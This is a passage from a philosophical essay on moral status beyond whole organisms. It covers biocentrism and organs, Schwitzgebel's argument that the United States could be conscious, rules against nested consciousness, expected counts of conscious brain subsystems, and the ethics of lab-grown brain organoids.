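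Lee (2024), in *Consciousness makes things matter*, rejects the second step, arguing that consciousness is what makes something able to be better or worse off. Plants are a difficulty for this view, because a gardener will say that a drought was bad for the roses. A defender can reply that the drought stopped the roses from growing as roses normally do, which is different from making them worse off.

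The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* mentions several philosophers who base moral standing on certain kinds of desire or agency that do not require a capacity for consciousness. On these views, a kidney could have moral standing even though it feels nothing, if it had desires of the relevant kind. But the behaviour of the pancreas and the liver gives little reason to think that organs have such desires.

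*Biocentrists* hold that every living organism matters morally, including those that feel nothing. The best-known biocentrist, Paul Taylor, argued in *Respect for Nature* (1986) that each organism has a good of its own. A tree takes no interest in anything, but we can say what is good for it without mentioning anybody's purposes, because its activities all tend towards its own survival, growth and reproduction. Taylor did not think having a good was enough to make something matter morally, and he argued separately that organisms deserve respect. The most natural way to apply his view to organs is to deny that they have a good of their own. A kidney's work is part of what the animal does to stay alive, so the goal, and the good that goes with it, belong to the animal.

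The philosopher John Basl attacked biocentrism in his 2019 book *The Death of the Ethic of Life*. According to Dunnington's review of the same title, Basl first tries to give biocentrists the best foundation he can find. If welfare consists of pleasant experiences or satisfied preferences, a weed has none. Biocentrists therefore need a theory on which something can do well or badly regardless of its state of mind, and Basl thinks such a theory can only be based on natural selection. On this theory, surviving and reproducing are a weed's ends because weeds exist only as a result of earlier weeds doing both. Weedkiller is bad for the weed because it frustrates those ends.

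But selection gives ends to many other things. People have selected corkscrews for opening bottles, so by the biocentrist's reasoning a corkscrew would have a welfare and matter morally. A biocentrist might insist that only natural selection counts. Basl replies that organisms would then have no ends if God had designed them, which is an odd position for a biocentrist to hold. Natural selection also sometimes acts on groups of organisms, so some apparently arbitrary groups would matter morally, but ecosystems, which many environmentalists most want to protect, would not.

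Organs fit this argument at least as well as corkscrews do. Dunnington's own example of a selected purpose is the heart, which would still qualify even if a requirement that purposes come from natural selection ruled out corkscrews.

This theory can give strange results for organs. Some lizards shed their tails when a predator seizes them, and the twitching tail distracts the predator while the lizard escapes. The tail has done what selection favoured, so on this theory things have gone well for it, even though the predator has probably eaten it. Biocentrists can't treat this as a problem only for organs, because whole organisms raise it too. Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn, and spawning is certainly one of their selected ends.

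Basl accepts that weeds and corkscrews have a welfare and gives up the fourth step. On his view, something can do well or badly without anyone having a duty to take that into account. Dunnington lists another option for biocentrists, which is to deny that selection is the source of a thing's ends. They could then use Mossio and colleagues' account of function, which defines functions in terms of systems that maintain themselves. A corkscrew does nothing to maintain itself, while a heart helps to maintain itself only by maintaining the whole body, so it is reasonable to ascribe the good to the body. This account separates organisms from organs better than selection does, but it doesn't explain why anyone should care whether a weed maintains itself.

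### A country with a mind

If moral status depends on feeling, an organ that could feel would have moral status even if it had no goals. Most people assume that only whole animals are conscious, not their parts or groups of them. Herbert Spencer relied on this assumption when he said that a community has no consciousness of its own.

Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that materialists should be less sure. Materialists, as he uses the word, think that a person is conscious because the matter in her has the right organisation. He imagines two alien species to show that this organisation need not look anything like ours:

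- A *supersquid* thinks with nodes in its thousand tentacles, which exchange signals by light. It can detach its tentacles and send them off to hunt while it carries on a single train of thought.
- An *anthead* looks like a woolly mammoth and makes excellent conversation, but its head and hump contain ten million insects instead of neurons. It loves Shakespeare, although none of the insects has any idea who he was.

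Schwitzgebel thinks a materialist has to call both of them conscious, because they talk and behave much as we do, and discounting them because of their unusual bodies would be mere prejudice. Most materialists also think rabbits are conscious, so they can't require much intelligence for consciousness. The United States then seems to qualify, because it responds to its surroundings, pursues goals in complicated ways and reports on its own condition. In *New Paper in Draft* (2012), Schwitzgebel left open whether we should accept this conclusion, give up materialism or become more sceptical about this style of metaphysics.

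The comparison with the anthead seems weakest for the country's reports about itself. An official who writes that the United States regrets an incident understands the sentence and is thinking about the country, but no insect understands the anthead's remarks about Shakespeare. Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, uses this kind of difference to offer materialists a principle, which is roughly that a group is not conscious if it works as it does because its members are thinking about the group. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, answers that the principle looks ad hoc and may not exclude every real group. It also makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members. Two groups could behave identically, yet one would be conscious and the other not, only because the first group's members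 had never noticed that they belonged to it.

### Can one conscious being contain another?

A more sweeping reply is that conscious beings never contain other conscious beings. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam stipulated that nothing capable of feeling pain has parts that can separately feel pain, to rule out the possibility that a swarm of bees feels pain as a single being. Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory*, which identifies consciousness with the integration of information, has a similar rule that when one integrated system contains another, only the one that integrates more information is conscious.

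Putnam's rule would settle the question without any examination of the organ. A woman's gut can't feel pain, because she can. But Ned Block showed that such rules have odd consequences. Suppose tiny conscious creatures entered the woman's brain and each took over the work of one neuron. She would still talk and complain of headaches, but Putnam's rule implies that she would no longer feel anything. Schwitzgebel raises a similar problem for Tononi. A large and complicated enough election might integrate more information than a human brain does. Tononi's theory would then imply that, at some point, a single extra postal ballot would make all the voters lose consciousness, although they would behave just as before.

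These cases are far-fetched, but they show a difficulty with both rules. Under either one, whether something is conscious depends partly on what surrounds it. A piece of brain might be conscious in a dish but stop being conscious inside a head, even if its internal activity stayed exactly the same.

People who find that unacceptable may be drawn to an argument from Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, which they wrote in 2022 for the research organisation Rethink Priorities:

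1. Some parts of a brain would be conscious if they operated in isolation.
2. A part that would be conscious in isolation is also conscious inside a larger conscious system.
3. So some parts of a brain are conscious.

The first premise is plausible for a cerebral hemisphere, because some people with severe epilepsy have had a whole hemisphere removed and are still conscious. There is no comparable evidence for smaller parts.

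Fischer and colleagues wanted to know whether this argument should affect how charities divide their money between people and animals. If every conscious part of a brain can suffer, and bigger brains have more such parts, a person in pain might contain far more suffering than a chicken in pain. They therefore worked out how many conscious subjects we should expect to find in one human brain. If *p* is the probability that all the assumptions are true, and *N* is the number of subjects if they are, the expected number is

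*pN* + (1 − *p*).

The second term covers the case where either assumption is false and the brain has just one subject. Suppose that each assumption has a probability of 0.2, and that there is one subject for every 220 million neurons, the number in a chicken's brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so *N* is about 400. Since *p* is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, the expected number is 16 + 0.96, or about 17. The other two rows use subjects the size of a small insect's brain, and add a third assumption, that the human brain divides into conscious groups of neurons that small.

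| Neurons per subject | Probability of each assumption | Probability that all are true | Subjects if they are | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.2 | 1 in 25 | about 400 | about 17 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 1 in 8,000 | 8.6 million | about 1,076 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 1 in 125 | 8.6 million | about 68,801 |

Someone who thinks there is only one chance in 8,000 that the assumptions are true should therefore still put the expected number of subjects in each head at over a thousand. This result depends more on the assumed size of the subjects than on any evidence about brains. The calculation also assumes that the subjects do not overlap, although there are countless ways to divide a brain into groups of 10,000 neurons and no obvious reason to prefer one of them.

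The arithmetic can also be applied to neurons outside the brain. The human gut has about 168 million, enough for three-quarters of a chicken's brain or for 16,800 small insects.

Fischer and colleagues do not believe the hypothesis, and their main reason also applies to the gut. On the standard versions of *functionalism*, a state is conscious because of how it relates to sensation, behaviour and other mental states. A fruit fly's 200,000 or so neurons evolved to keep a fly alive and help it reproduce. Any 200,000 neurons in a human brain evolved to contribute a little to what a person does, so it would be remarkable if they were organised in the same way as a fly's. The gut's neurons also evolved to run one organ rather than a whole animal.

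They also think that people misuse scientific theories of consciousness. Researchers look for brain activity that occurs when people report an experience and is absent when they don't. If the same kind of activity occurs in something that can't report anything, the research doesn't show that it has experiences. Electrons, for example, influence one another back and forth, which in the abstract resembles a process that some researchers associate with consciousness, but nobody has found that this interaction between electrons accompanies reports of experience.

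Fischer and colleagues advise against acting on the hypothesis for now. Even if it were true, it would not simply favour people, because animals would have conscious subsystems too. The theories that support it also make it more likely that very simple animals are conscious, such as the 1.5 to 2.5 million mites that the average person carries. The problem of what to count would also arise for AI, because a conscious AI system might have conscious subsystems of its own, as Fischer and colleagues mention.

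### Brain organoids

For more than a decade, scientists have been growing small clusters of human brain cells, called *brain organoids*, from stem cells. They use them to study conditions such as bipolar disorder and Alzheimer's disease, often in place of animals. Organoids made from heart cells begin to beat on their own. *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* asks why consciousness should be the only brain function that brain organoids could never acquire. A possible answer is that consciousness may require a body, unlike the beating of heart muscle.

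Van Till and Bunnik (2024), in *The End of Personification*, object that talk of conscious or intelligent organoids commits the mereological fallacy. This objection doesn't fit an organoid in a dish well, because the organoid isn't part of an animal. *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey* describes it as the whole being. Bennett and Hacker could still make a separate objection, about behaviour, that the organoid does nothing resembling what a creature in pain does.

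In *Human Brain Organoids and the Mereological Fallacy* (2025), Owen, Hight and Hudetz reply to van Till and Bunnik that whether there is a fallacy depends on how consciousness is related to the brain. If a conscious experience *is* a certain process in the brain, as the philosopher J. J. C. Smart held, an organoid with the same process would have the experience. They contrast this with a version of *hylomorphism*, a view that goes back to Aristotle. In this version, consciousness is a capacity of a whole living subject, who uses her brain to exercise it, so an organoid that isn't a subject can't be conscious, however closely its activity resembles a brain's. Scientists can't decide between these views by recording from the organoid, so anyone who makes the charge of fallacy is assuming an answer to the question the charge was meant to settle.

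Matthew Owen has become more doubtful that organoids could be conscious. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues reported that a flat layer of brain cells had learned to play a simple video game like ping-pong, and they described the cells as showing sentience. Owen told Undark, in *Why Lab-Grown Brain Cells Might Never Become Conscious* (2025), that he takes this to mean only that the cells adapted to stimuli, as a grapevine does when it grows up a support. The evidence is also limited. Owen observes in *Cerebral Organoids Conscious Subjects or Zombies* (2020) that researchers already know a patient is a subject before they study her brain, but with an organoid they have only the neural activity.

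Levin and Resnik think it is no longer enough to compare organoids with human brains, or to assume that an organoid has no body to control because it lacks sense organs and can't move. It might, for example, regulate its own chemistry in ways that people find hard to notice. Levin and Resnik call for ethical categories that could cover many unfamiliar kinds of mind, and ask what we owe to the agents we create.

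They are right that an organoid's mind, if it had one, might be quite unlike ours. But we can't work out what we owe it from their account of agency. They count a thermostat as an agent and leave open how and when consciousness arises, so they need another reason to think an organoid matters more than a thermostat. If the reason is that the organoid might feel something, they face the same question as Owen.

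*Integrating neural organoids and AI* argues that present concern about organoids is out of proportion. Surgeons sometimes remove pieces of brain that are larger and more mature than any organoid, and scientists study them without anyone supposing that the tissue is conscious. It is fair to ask for consistency, but someone could also be consistent by worrying about the removed tissue. The comparison is less reassuring about future organoids. In Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, the Stanford bioethicist Hank Greely estimates that 20 connected organoids could be about the size of a mouse's brain, and he has little doubt that mice feel pain. He doesn't think that organoids are sentient yet. The biologist Alysson Muotri is among the few who think they may already be conscious in their own way.

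Ethics boards oversee research on people, and other committees oversee research on animals, but Greely told The Scientist, in *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics*, that no regulator is responsible for organoids as such. Scientists also transplant human organoids into the brains of animals, where they may form new connections. *The Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Transplantation in Animals* explains that, on integrated information theory, an organoid fully integrated with a rat's brain is no longer a separate subject, because only the combined brain is conscious. If that is correct, the committee that protects the rat already protects the only subject involved. A large organoid in a dish, which no committee protects, might be a subject in its own right.
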